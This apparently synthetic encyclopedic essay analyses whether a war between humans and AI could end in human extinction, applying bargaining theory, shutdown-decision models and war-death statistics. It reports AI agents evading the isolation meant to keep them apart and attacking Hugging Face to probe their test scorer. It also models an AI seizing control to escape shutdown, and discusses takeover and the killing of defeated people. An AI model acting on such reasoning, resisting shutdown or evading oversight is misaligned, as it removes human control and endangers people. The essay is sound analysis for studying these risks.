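# Whether a war between humans and AI could end in human extinction, and the part nuclear winter might play

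## What a war between humans and AI would mean

A war between humans and artificial intelligence is a hypothetical conflict in which one or more AI systems, with goals opposed to humanity's, use force against people on a large scale. The idea gets serious attention because several companies are trying to build systems that can plan and act on their own across most kinds of work, and nobody yet has a reliable way to make such systems pursue the goals their developers intended. Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues other goals.

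The worst result of such a war would be human extinction, but people disagree about whether a war could go that far. Some expect that an AI would not value human survival and so would have no reason to avoid even a nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that soot from burning cities might bring. Others answer that wars seldom aim to kill everyone, that an AI might need people or could spare them with little effort, and that killing more than eight billion people is physically very hard. They disagree partly because "war", "defeat" and "extinction" can each mean several things, and an argument that works for one meaning often fails for another.

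### Who would be fighting

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the political science of war to a conflict between humans and AI. He defines war as any "large-scale, violent, sustained conflict, fought for the sake of achieving some goal". This definition doesn't require states, armies or territory, so the AI side could be a single system far more capable than any person, many identical copies of a weaker system, or a coalition of different systems organized as something like a union, a company or a government.

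It is unclear how separate AI systems would come to act as one side, but Goldstein suggests they could do so gradually. They might begin with small joint actions, such as labour strikes at the companies that employ them, then pool money for research that benefits them all, adopt voting rules, and set up forces for their mutual protection, which they could later fund by taxing other AI systems. They may not need a government of their own, though. Most wars today are civil wars, which also cause most deaths in war, and AI systems inside a human country could fight one as loosely organised guerrillas, most easily where the state is weak. Goldstein's argument requires only enough collective decision-making for the AI side to compete with human states. Humans might not stay united, and a real war might well have people and AI systems on both sides.

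AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction, have already organised themselves without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that the company OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used no violence, so this was not war, and they seem to have attacked mainly to find out how their test's automatic scorer worked.

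### How strong the AI side would have to be

Goldstein analyzes AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and hold roughly human-level power. Strategic reasoning means anticipating what others will decide and planning around it. The condition on power does the most to define the question. A system much weaker than humanity might have hostile goals but be unable to fight for them. The theory of war doesn't apply to a vastly stronger system, just as it doesn't apply to a person who steps on an anthill. Goldstein thinks there is a wide range between these extremes, where AI systems could carry out cyberattacks, chemical and biological attacks or drone strikes, but humans could hurt them badly in return. An AI faces a hard choice about whether to fight only in this middle range.

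Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, explains more exactly why the upper end drops out. The harm humans can do to an AI affects its choices only as a fraction of what the AI can produce. If humans can destroy ten data centres, an AI that runs on twenty loses half its capacity, while an AI that runs on ten thousand loses a thousandth. Unless the human capacity for harm grows as fast as the AI's capability, this fraction falls towards zero. Mohseni assumes this decline and does not prove it, though the assumption seems natural for an AI whose economy is growing quickly.

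Past that point, a failure to agree need not lead to war. The AI might outbid people for land, energy and materials, leaving them poorer without fighting them. Or it might leave them alone, if it can get what it wants without touching anything they have. Mohseni accepts both possibilities. Concluding that an overwhelmingly strong AI would kill everyone therefore requires a further premise about what the AI wants.

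The middle range may be narrow. Goldstein takes seriously the prospect that AI systems will be used to improve AI systems, with each gain speeding up the next. In that case, AI might go quickly from too weak to fight to too strong to resist, and a system able to plan ahead would have some reason to avoid conflict until then. A theory of war between near-equals would then apply only to a brief period, though possibly the one in which humans still had choices to make.

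Some critics reject the picture of two adversaries. They compare an AI disaster to a hurricane or an asteroid impact, which happens to people and cannot be bargained with. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes a similar case, which need not involve a battle. A highly capable system alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes, and humans die out because the system is indifferent to their survival.

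The hurricane comparison is fair for an AI that humans can neither harm nor help, but it fails in the middle range, where the AI still has something to lose. A hurricane keeps its course whatever people do, whereas a strategic reasoner changes its plans when it expects resistance or sees something to gain from cooperation. Treating such a system as a party to a bargain also assumes less than the critics suppose. Mohseni's account requires only that the two sides can want different things, that each can affect how well the other does, and that the division of resources between them depends on what each would have if they stopped cooperating. It does not require talks, or any view about whether the AI has an inner life.

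### Defeat, mass death and extinction

If humans lost a war with AI, they would no longer decide what happens to them. This outcome is usually called AI takeover, in which misaligned systems seize effectively all power, whether or not people survive. Defeat and mass death are separate outcomes, because everyone could survive a takeover and humanity could win a war that killed billions.

Extinction would require much more than either. As ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the very wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. Human efforts to learn about the threat and respond to it would also have to fail. A little over eight billion people are alive today. A war that killed 99 percent of them would be by far the worst event in history, but it would still leave some 80 million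 people, far more than the species needs to continue. People often go from arguing that civilisation would collapse to concluding that everyone would die, but most of the difficulty in causing extinction lies in killing the last one percent.

Estimates of existential risk or global catastrophe are not estimates of the chance that nobody survives, because both terms include outcomes other than human extinction. An existential risk, in the standard definition that ÓhÉigeartaigh gives, threatens either the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A takeover that left a billion people alive under permanent AI rule could therefore count as an existential catastrophe. Global catastrophe is a looser term. One proposed threshold is ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, and another is the death of a tenth of the world's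 population. Survey results can be just as broad. In one survey that Goldstein cites, AI researchers answered a question about outcomes "as bad as human extinction", which can include outcomes that people survive.

Extinction could also come at two different times. It could result from the fighting itself, through weapons or their after-effects, including a famine that continued for years after the fighting ended. Or it could come after humans had lost, if an AI that already controlled them then killed them. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* emphasizes the second possibility. It argues that people who had lost control would probably not regain it, so an AI could take as long as it liked to kill those who remained, even by low-tech means such as setting one part of the population against another.

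If that is right, the killing power of any single weapon matters less than it seems to. A nuclear war that spared a tenth of humanity would not itself cause extinction, but it might leave no one able to prevent it. The argument assumes that humans would not regain control once they lost it, which is a bigger assumption the longer the AI's rule has to last. It also raises the question of why an AI would kill the survivors. During a war it might kill people because they are dangerous to it, but after victory they no longer would be, so it would need another reason to continue, or at least a use for the world that left no room for them.

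### Why the two sides might settle instead

Most conflicts of interest end without violence. The standard explanation is the bargaining model of war, which goes back to *Rationalist explanations for war* by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). Fearon showed that, under very broad conditions, two rational states would both prefer some settlement to a risky and destructive fight.

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, which could be territory, resources or control over some part of the economy. If they fight, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, the war destroys 20 percent of the prize, and the winner takes what is left. A then has an even chance of getting 0.8 or nothing, so war is worth 0.4 to A on average, and the same to B. Any peaceful split that gives A more than 0.4 and less than 0.6 therefore leaves both sides better off than fighting.

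In general, let p be A's chance of winning and d the fraction that war destroys. A expects p(1 − d) from war and will accept no less in a deal. B expects (1 − p)(1 − d), so the most B will let A have is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). (Goldstein's draft gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the least B will accept for itself, and it must be subtracted from 1 to give the limit on A's share.) The gap between the two limits is d, so the range of possible deals is as wide as the share that war would destroy, whatever the odds of victory.

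| AI's chance of winning | Share war destroys | AI expects from war | Humans expect from war | AI's share in deals both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 70% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.56 to 0.76 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

In the last row, near the top of the power range, a deal still exists, but it leaves humans with between one and two percent of the prize. The AI loses very little if it ignores the offer and fights.

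A peaceful settlement is still possible when one side is unhappy with what it has now. Suppose the AI holds 0.3 of the prize today and could expect 0.4 from war. It would rather fight than leave things as they are. But if the humans raise its share to 0.4, they keep 0.6, which is more than the 0.4 they could expect from fighting. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this difference is exactly what the war would have destroyed, so the side making the offer always does better to concede, however large the concession, as long as both sides know the facts and fighting would destroy part of the prize.

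*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion than the bargaining model, using a model in which the two sides cannot make a deal. Humans choose whether to trust a human-level AI or strike it first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would gain, or at least lose nothing, by turning on people who trusted it, conflict is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice. That is a real danger, but the result assumes that humans can offer the AI nothing that would change its incentive. The bargaining model is meant to examine whether such an offer is available.

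That offer works only if the two sides roughly agree on the odds. Suppose war would destroy 20 percent of a prize worth 1, and the AI and the humans each believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning. Each then expects 0.56 from war, and no division of the prize can give both of them that much. At that level of destruction, bargaining breaks down once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent.

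Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is unusually likely between humans and AI. Scores on AI tests do not show how likely an AI is to win a war, there are no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from, and some weapons that work on people, such as germs and gas, may do nothing to software. The two sides might still arrive at similar guesses, since the odds are hard for both to judge. But AI systems may weigh evidence quite differently from people, each side has a motive to bluff, and many humans may assume that a machine could never beat them. If the humans are certain of winning, then with the same 20 percent loss a deal is possible only if the AI puts its own chances at 25 percent or lower.

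Even sides that agree about the odds may fight if one cannot trust the other to keep a deal, which is known as a commitment problem. Trust matters more when defeat could mean extinction. In Powell's version of the model, the losing state is "eliminated" and gets zero, but a state can disappear while its people live on, so the death of everyone should score below zero. If, in the first example, humans count extinction as a loss of 0.4 on top of losing the prize, war is worth only 0.2 to them, and they would accept any deal that gave the AI up to 0.8. Fear of extinction makes them willing to settle on much worse terms, but only if they believe that the settlement would keep them alive. If they expect the AI to kill them later anyway, the deal is worth little more to them than defeat, and they may as well fight while they have a chance of winning.

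## Why a war with AI might not stop short of total defeat

Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, points out that nearly all wars end because the enemies agree to stop, although both could go on fighting. So failing to reach a deal before a war doesn't by itself lead to total defeat. Something must also keep the two sides from settling later, when both have seen the harm the war does.

Goldstein thinks a war between humans and AI systems could become total, with each side trying to incapacitate the other completely. This might happen if the two sides disagree about who would win, if the AI side grows stronger so fast that nobody can trust its promises, and if there is no obvious place to stop.

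### What the two sides would learn from fighting

Besides poor tests and the lack of earlier wars, Goldstein expects disagreement because developers train AI systems by rewarding success without specifying a method, which leaves people with little insight into how a system would pursue a goal. A system that behaved predictably in testing may use surprising strategies in a new setting. It may also make decisions in nanoseconds, and nobody knows how much that speed would help in a war, especially one over access to information or control of parts of the internet.

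But fighting tends to reduce disagreement. Wagner compares limited fighting to an experiment that tests rival hypotheses about how a fight to the finish would end (quoted in the student notes in Wikisum's *Wagner*). As the two sides see the results, their estimates move closer together, until both prefer some settlement to more fighting. In *Logics of War* (2013), Alex Weisiger studied two centuries of wars between states and found that leaders who wrongly expected an easy victory usually learned of their mistake quickly and with fairly few deaths, which opened the way to a negotiated peace.

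The two sides in a war with AI might learn less about each other from fighting than human opponents do. A battle in January would be a poor guide to the odds in June if the AI side had improved its software in the meantime. Each side might also hide its own weakness. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, models a government that makes offers to rebels but cannot commit to keeping its terms. Rebels who accept an offer reveal that they are weak, and the government can then offer less. Weak rebels therefore have a reason to keep fighting, as would a weak AI or a weak humanity.

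Even so, disagreement about the odds poorly explains a war that continues until total defeat. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war both sides usually understand each other's capabilities and resolve, yet many such wars continue. Better information can also make war more likely. In the 1930s, British leaders were unsure how much would satisfy Hitler, and they went to war as they became confident that he wanted more than they were willing to concede. Humans might also go to war if they became certain that an AI wanted something they could never give up.

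### Why a growing AI might be unable to make peace

A change in relative power can cause war even when both sides know all the facts. Suppose humans have a 70 percent chance of beating an AI today but expect only a 40 percent chance next year. The disputed prize yields 1 each year, and war would permanently destroy 20 percent of it. Fighting now would give humans an expected 0.56 a year. If they wait, the most the AI can give them this year is the whole prize. But from next year the AI could expect 0.48 a year from war and would accept no less, which leaves humans at most 0.52. Waiting gives them 0.44 more in the first year and 0.04 less in every year after, so they would do better to fight now over any period longer than twelve years.

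The AI would be glad to promise humans more than 0.52, because a war today is worth only 0.24 a year to it. But humans have no reason to believe the promise, since a stronger AI could break it and fight for more. Powell shows that two sides who care enough about the future will fight in this situation if

s(1 − d) > d,

where s is the shift in the odds and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. When war destroys 20 percent, the odds have to move by more than 25 percentage points before the sides can renegotiate. With a smaller shift, the declining side does better to give ground a little at a time.

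The more destructive the war would be, the harder this condition is to meet. If fighting would destroy half the prize, the odds would have to move by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible, so the declining side would never gain by attacking first. The prospect of a nuclear war could therefore prevent war even while an AI was growing quickly. This result assumes that both sides would lose the same share. If the AI's machines would survive a war that ruined humans, the AI could demand more later, and a smaller shift in the odds would be enough to make humans attack.

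Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large shifts in power. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they increasingly help build their successors. He thinks sudden gains are the most dangerous because they leave the weaker side little time to rearm, find allies or seek a compromise. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent such a shift. But none of this evidence measures how much an AI's chance of winning a war would change. Software can improve in weeks, but an AI that needed more weapons, factories or power stations would have to wait for someone to build them.

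An advantage for whichever side strikes first has much the same effect. Suppose two sides are evenly matched, but whichever attacks first has a 65 percent chance of winning. Each side can then expect 0.52 of the prize from a surprise attack, and no division gives both that much. Powell explains this as another shift in power, because a side that chooses to talk gives its enemy the chance to strike first. Humans and AI could easily be in this position, because a shutdown works best before the AI has copied itself elsewhere, and a cyberattack by the AI works best before people disconnect their systems.

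Some deals would change the balance of power. An AI might want the right to improve itself, and humans might want a reliable off-switch. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either, because any concession makes one side stronger in the next dispute. This seems too pessimistic about self-improvement. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which the sides never fight over such concessions if each one changes the odds of winning only slightly, so humans and an AI might agree on slow, limited improvements. An off-switch is harder to grant in small steps, since it either works or it doesn't.

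### When the threat of shutdown leads to war

The off-switch is also at the centre of a model from January 2026. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Denis Saklakov asks when an AI would seize control of its own future rather than live with the risk that humans might shut it down. The AI earns 1 unit of reward at every step while it runs. It values each step at a fraction γ of the one before, so a γ close to 1 means that it cares a great deal about the distant future. If it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability p at each step. If it seizes control, it pays a one-time cost C and then runs forever. The two choices are worth

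cooperating: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

seizing control: γ / (1 − γ) − C.

For a patient AI with γ = 0.99 that faces a 1 percent risk of shutdown at each step, cooperating is worth about 50 steps of reward, and seizing control is worth 99 minus the reward lost by fighting. It would therefore fight unless that loss were at least 49 steps. An AI with γ = 0.9 and a 10 percent risk would accept losing a little under 4 steps. One with γ = 0.5 and a 50 percent risk would not fight even if it lost nothing by fighting, because it gives too little weight to later rewards.

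In Saklakov's model, conflict is the only equilibrium whenever the AI stands to gain in this way. But he assumes that every attempt to seize control succeeds. If failure meant shutdown, the patient AI would need a better than 51 percent chance of success to prefer fighting, even if fighting had no other downside. The Debrief's *Conflict or Coexistence?* reports a similar view from Goldstein, who expects conflict to become rational for AI systems once their chance of success outweighs the human ability to shut them down.

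The result also depends on the risk of shutdown staying fixed. If the patient AI had to give up 10 steps of reward to seize control, humans could make cooperation the better choice for it by cutting that risk from one in 100 per step to less than about one in 800. So a believable promise to use the off switch very rarely could prevent the war. But if people feared the AI, they would want to use the switch more often, which would give the AI more reason to fight.

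Saklakov considers only one AI and one united human authority, and he doesn't settle what happens to an AI that resists an attack. If resisting would be worse for the AI than accepting shutdown, the two sides would no longer be certain to fight. A "confrontation" in his model also need not end in extinction. It means permanently removing human control, so a takeover in which nobody died would count.

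### How enemies keep a war limited

Two sides at war can still agree to hold back. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that enemies often do this without negotiating, by stopping at focal points, which are places or distinctions that each side expects the other to notice. If several people must each name the same positive number without talking, most choose 1. In war, a shoreline can be a focal point, because crossing water is more clearly a new step than advancing another mile on land. During the Korean War, China and the United States confined the fighting to Korea. The line between conventional and nuclear weapons is also a focal point, and each side stops there partly because it expects the other to.

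Goldstein emphasizes Schelling's point that such limits hold best when they bind both sides, so that if one side crosses a line, the other can answer in kind. In 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed aiming at an enemy's armed forces rather than its cities, to give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities. The proposal would have given little incentive to an enemy that had no cities of its own to protect.

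A war with AI may lack the restraints that can keep wars between humans from ending in total defeat. If any AI system can join the fighting, there may be no AI civilians for humans to spare in return for the safety of their own, and perhaps no AI farmland or cities to threaten. Distance protects human enemies from each other because armies grow weaker far from home, but it may give little protection against software. The usual distinctions between acceptable and unacceptable weapons may also fail. An AI could start a biological war, for instance, without fearing the same in return.

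Restraint is harder still because many data centres stand in or near cities, so humans might be unable to bomb the AI's hardware without killing many of their own people. But the AI couldn't destroy those cities without losing the machines there. Goldstein probably understates how much an AI would have to lose. Its programs may be easy to copy, but they run on chips in buildings that need electricity. Even if nobody lived in the AI's sites, both sides would have valuable places that the other could destroy.

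Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, a game in which two players do best by cooperating but each is safer alone if the other might not cooperate. He gives these payoffs:

| Humans | AI | Humans receive | AI receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited war | Limited war | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Limited war | Total war | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total war | Limited war | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total war | Total war | 0.1 | 0.1 |

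Each side's best choice depends on what it expects from the other. If the other side shows restraint with probability q, restraint is worth 0.4q and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q). Restraint is worth more only if q is above 50 percent.

The threat of extinction would make people more wary of holding back. Suppose an unrestrained AI would wipe out a restrained humanity, and humans count this as a loss of 0.4 instead of a payoff of 0. If the other payoffs stay the same, humans should hold back only if they think the AI is more than 83 percent likely to hold back too. A fairly small doubt about the AI's restraint could then start a total war that neither side wanted.

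Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but it is easier to solve than the one a growing AI creates. In the stag hunt, a side that expects restraint does best to show restraint too, so it has no reason to break its word. The two sides only need to convince each other that they will show restraint. Powell considers such games a weak explanation of war because they have a peaceful equilibrium that is better for everyone, and a further argument must show why the players would fail to reach it.

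Goldstein also argues that humans and AI would lack shared focal points for limiting a war. Yet an AI that learned from human writing would know what borders, hospitals and nuclear weapons mean to people, and unlike many of the enemies Schelling had in mind, the two sides could talk at length. Talk alone might not be enough, because even an AI that planned total war would want humans to hold back, which would raise its payoff from 0.1 to 0.3. It would promise restraint whether or not it meant to keep the promise, so humans would look for evidence in its actions.

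### Why mistrust can lead to a fight to the finish

A side that cannot trust any peace can also make itself safe by leaving its enemy unable to fight again. The political scientist Dan Reiter tests this explanation on more than twenty cases in *How Wars End*. Each side learns from combat what terms it can reasonably demand. But Reiter argues that a side that expects its enemy to break the peace may refuse limited terms even when the odds are bad, because total victory would remove the need for trust.

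Weisiger likewise traces the most destructive wars to mistrust of an opponent's intentions. States that attack to prevent their own decline tend to have ambitious aims and to keep them even when the war goes badly. Their opponents sometimes take the attack as proof that the attacker will always be aggressive, and then demand unconditional surrender. The same could happen if people tried to destroy an AI before it became too strong. The AI might conclude that people would try again after any ceasefire, and people might see its resistance as proof that they were right to attack.

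The two sides may also find it hard to imagine a defeat that the loser would survive. People can occupy a country and replace its government, but they might not feel safe from hostile software until they had deleted every copy, since a single surviving copy could restore it. An AI that cared about continuing to exist would then lose everything by surrendering. Threats to punish it for escalating would do little to deter it, because it would already expect to be deleted if it lost.

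Estimates of how long such a war might last depend on which past wars are comparable. Powell cites figures showing that only six of 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted five years or more. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted that long. If AI systems fought from inside human countries, civil wars would be the better guide, though a fast-growing AI might win or lose much sooner.

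Mistrust does not always lead to total victory. Reiter accepts that fighting to the finish may be unattractive, and a side may settle because it sees no way to win. The political scientists Leventoğlu and Slantchev describe how destruction can make peace more credible by leaving less to gain from further fighting. By then, both sides may have lost more than the prize was worth. For this to end a war with AI, the AI would also have to lose something it valued. If people suffered nearly all the damage, the AI would have no more reason to stop than before.

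### Commitments and limits that people could build

An AI might be able to make promises that people cannot. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2026) considers two AI systems that can prove to each other how they will bargain. Each chooses a procedure that determines what it demands and what it does if talks fail, and this procedure can depend on what the other system has chosen. For example, an AI could demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise accept half. It could also hand its decisions to a successor trained to bargain in a certain way, or let others check its commitments with interpretability tools (methods for working out what is happening inside an AI model).

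Such commitments, if humans could check them, would remove the main obstacle to peace in the example of the growing AI. Peace failed there because the AI couldn't promise to demand less than its future strength would allow. An AI that could bind itself and its successors might guarantee humans 0.6 of the prize each year. Humans would prefer that to the 0.56 they could expect from war, and the AI would keep 0.4 instead of 0.24.

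Humans may be unable to check an AI's commitment, though, because they would have to judge it with tools that the AI might understand better than they do. The AI would also need assurance from humans, who would struggle to guarantee a promise not to use an off-switch, because governments change and one company cannot speak for another. DiGiovanni assumes that both sides know the relevant facts and that every commitment is fully credible, so his model leaves out the difficulties that worry Goldstein most. Even fully credible commitments can cause a conflict. If one side commits to taking at least half the prize and the other to taking at least 70 percent, their demands add up to more than the whole prize and neither can back down.

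People could also create some of the missing limits in advance. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested in 1955 that rival powers publish price lists for acts of war. Goldstein adapts the idea to AI by matching each human city with a cluster of computers, so that an AI would know which cluster it would lose if it destroyed a city. He also suggests separating civilian AI systems from military ones, and giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border they could fight over and stop at.

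A price list would work only if the AI valued the computers and couldn't easily replace them. Territory might help a hostile AI prepare for war. Goldstein's proposal to cap the growth of AI capabilities deals more directly with shifts in power, since slower growth would give the two sides time to renegotiate. All these measures would be much easier to adopt before a war than during one, when each side would distrust the other's reasons for proposing them.

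### Why total defeat need not mean extinction

Even if all of these measures fail and the war becomes total, extinction need not follow, because a side can lose its ability to fight while most of its people are still alive. In an account of his book on the website Rorotoko, Reiter writes that total victory lets the winner annex the loser, occupy its territory or change its government. Any of these solves the problem of trust, and none requires killing the whole population. Paraguay survived the Paraguayan War of 1864 to 1870, which by Weisiger's account killed a larger share of people than any other modern war.

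An AI that fought for its own safety would need to stop people from shutting it down, attacking its hardware or building a rival. That might require terrible violence against governments, armies and industry, but not killing every farmer on a remote island.

The best argument for killing the survivors anyway is that guarding them might take more resources. Powell notes that a state may attack an enemy it could deter if deterring it forever would cost more than a war. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might "drive us to war", although the United States never launched that war. A very patient AI would have more reason to kill the survivors, because future expenses would matter more to it. At γ = 0.99, an expense of 1 at every step, starting now, has a discounted total of 100, so the AI would gain by spending anything less than that to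 end the expense permanently.

But this calculation changes as the number of survivors falls, because a small, powerless population takes few resources to guard, and the last people in remote places would take many to find. Saving resources would therefore give an AI little reason to kill everyone, and extinction would depend on its other goals or on its indifference to people.

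## Why wars between humans have rarely aimed at extermination

Human history gives the best reason to think that people would survive even a total defeat by AI. Armies have often had an enemy population completely in their power and have nearly always stopped killing while most of it was still alive. They usually wanted land, tribute, obedience or safety, and could get these without killing everyone. An AI that fought for similar things might also stop while most people were still alive.

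How well this argument applies to a war with AI depends on why human victors stopped short of extermination, because some of their reasons would not matter to an AI. There have also been terrible exceptions, in which one side destroyed most of a people.

### How much of humanity wars have killed

Most wars kill a small part of the population. According to *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations*, which covers 1990 to 2017, countries at war lost an average of about 55 people per 100,000 in battle each year. Civilians in those countries also died at a higher rate than civilians in countries without conflict, though poverty may explain part of the difference.

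*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. None killed more than 19 percent of the people then alive. The shares below are calculated from the paper's estimates of deaths and world population.

| Conflict | Dates | Middle estimate of deaths | Share of world population |
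|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms wars, China | 184–280 | 38 million | 19% |
| An Lushan rebellion, China | 755–763 | 13 million | 5.4% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 15 million | 0.9% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 73 million | 3.2% |

The oldest figures are the least reliable. The estimate for the An Lushan rebellion relies on a fall in China's tax census, which might only mean that fewer officials were left to count people. Cirillo and Taleb think the true number could be a tenth as large. Historians also tend to combine many separate campaigns under one name. The Three Kingdoms wars, for example, lasted almost a century, long enough for several generations to be born.

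Vasco Grilo calculates in *Can a war cause human extinction* that world population grew even during the two world wars, by about 2 percent in the First and almost 5 percent in the Second. In the worst year since 1816, combatant deaths equaled 0.15 percent of the world population.

### How much worse a war could get

The worst war so far need not be close to the worst possible one. In the 1940s the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law, a pattern in which larger events become rarer at a steady rate and no size is typical. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this on 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The pattern fits wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. The chance that such a war kills at least x people in battle is proportional to

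x^−(α − 1), with α about 1.53.

Wars at least ten times as large are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare. The same model gives a 43 percent chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years. The pattern is similar in Cirillo and Taleb's longer record, where conflicts ten times as large are about 4.6 times as rare.

The relative calm since 1945 doesn't show that this danger has passed. Only five wars with more than 26,625 battle deaths began between 1940 and 2003. But when Clauset simulated history with a constant risk of war, he found a 62 percent chance of a period at least that long and that peaceful. The calm would have to continue for about a century after 2003 before anyone could rule out chance.

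The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had hoped to find war in decline. He looked at three meanings of "decline" and found a decline in only one case, at the end of the Cold War. He was more worried by how large wars can become. He said political scientists study how wars start but hardly study why a few grow so much bigger than the rest.

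Stephen Clare and Rani Martin report in *How bad could a war get* that, under Braumoeller's power law, any new war has a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as bad as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people. If a war breaks out every two years, the power law implies about a 1.2 percent chance of an extinction-level war by 2100.

That number depends on small differences in how steeply the curve falls. Clare and Martin found published estimates of α from 1.35 to 1.74. If the curve continued to eight billion deaths, one in nine wars as large as the Second World War would kill that many people under the lowest estimate, and one in 97 under the highest. Only two of the seven works they reviewed compared the power law with other curves, and both found others that fit about as well.

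A power law also takes no account of how many people there are. Grilo points out that it gives a war with 800 million deaths the same chance of growing tenfold as a war with eight billion deaths, although there is nobody left to kill in the larger one. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this limit by stretching the scale. If y is the number of deaths in a conflict, H is the world's population and L is the smallest conflict counted, they replace y with

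z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

For most conflicts, z is almost equal to the death toll, y, but it goes to infinity as deaths approach the whole population. Fitting a curve to z and converting the result back to y gives an estimate of the average death toll. With past deaths scaled up to today's population, the estimated average for conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths is about 37 million, twice the average in the raw record.

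The adjustment keeps the model's death tolls from exceeding the world's population, but it can't show how hard the last survivors would be to kill. With Cirillo and Taleb's values, the formula implies that over a third of wars that killed 99 percent of humanity would leave at most one person alive. This figure comes from the shape of the formula near its limit, where there are no data from past wars.

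Grilo's estimate is far lower than Braumoeller's. He fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of years from 1816 to 2014 and took the median result of the 100 best fits. This put the yearly chance of extinction through war at about 6 in 100 trillion. A power law fitted to the same years gave about 1 in 8,000. Among the 102 curves that fit almost perfectly, the yearly chance ranged from zero to 15.7 percent. Clauset objected that Grilo's measure of fit is a poor guide for this kind of data.

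Clare replied to Grilo that his own earlier estimate of about 1 percent this century had been too high. But he said one extinction-level war every 15 trillion years was far too low a rate for a world with some 12,000 nuclear warheads. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* later estimated a 0.05 to 2 percent chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century, a category that includes outcomes people survive.

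Clare is probably right that both numbers were wrong, but we can't tell from the war data how wrong they were. The data are even less informative about a war with AI, and Grilo himself says he would assess the chance of AI killing everyone separately from the chance of a great-power war doing so. Clare and Martin describe a 2004 study in which Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky suggested two reasons to expect fewer enormous wars than a power law predicts: the public pushes harder for peace as a war draws in more people, and the largest wars become too complicated to manage. Both reasons seem weaker for an AI, which has no public at home and might manage complicated operations better than any general staff.

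### Wars that destroyed most of the losing side

Measuring war deaths as a share of world population makes human restraint look greater than it was. Every side in these wars was human, so no winner could have survived the death of everyone. In a war with AI, all of humanity might be on the losing side. The better measure is therefore the share of the losing people that the winners killed, and by this measure the record is much worse.

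Carthage is the oldest famous example. In 149 BC the Carthaginians gave up their weapons to Rome in the hope of peace. The Romans then ordered them to abandon their city and move inland. They refused, and after a siege of about three years the Romans burned the city and sold the survivors, some 50,000 by the ancient account, into slavery. This ended Carthage as a state and a city, and some historians call it a genocide. But the Romans spared nearby cities that had sided with them, and people in the region went on speaking the Carthaginians' language for centuries. The Romans also kept the farmland, which later supplied Rome with grain, and the story that they ploughed salt into it is a modern legend.

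The Paraguayan War of 1864 to 1870 shows that a war can kill much of a population even when the winners do not intend to exterminate it. Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay declared in their treaty of alliance that they were fighting Paraguay's government and not its people. But Paraguay's ruler, Francisco Solano López, fought until Brazilian soldiers killed him, and hunger and disease killed a large part of the population. Clare and Martin think the war plausibly killed more than half of all Paraguayans, but they stress how uncertain the estimates are. Historians' estimates range from less than a fifth to about two-thirds, largely because they disagree about the prewar population. Even by the highest estimate of the death toll, more than 100,000 people survived, and the country recovered.

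Some colonial wars did aim at extermination. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, General Lothar von Trotha announced in October 1904 that his troops would shoot any Herero man found in the colony and drive out the women and children. Many Herero died of thirst in the desert. The government in Berlin made him withdraw the order after about two months. The army put survivors in camps, where many more died doing forced labour. Between half and four-fifths of the Herero may have died. In Tasmania, violence, disease and forced removal cut the Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred within about thirty years of British settlement, though their descendants live there today. The settlers wanted the land for sheep and had little use for Aboriginal workers, so the value of their labour did little to protect them.

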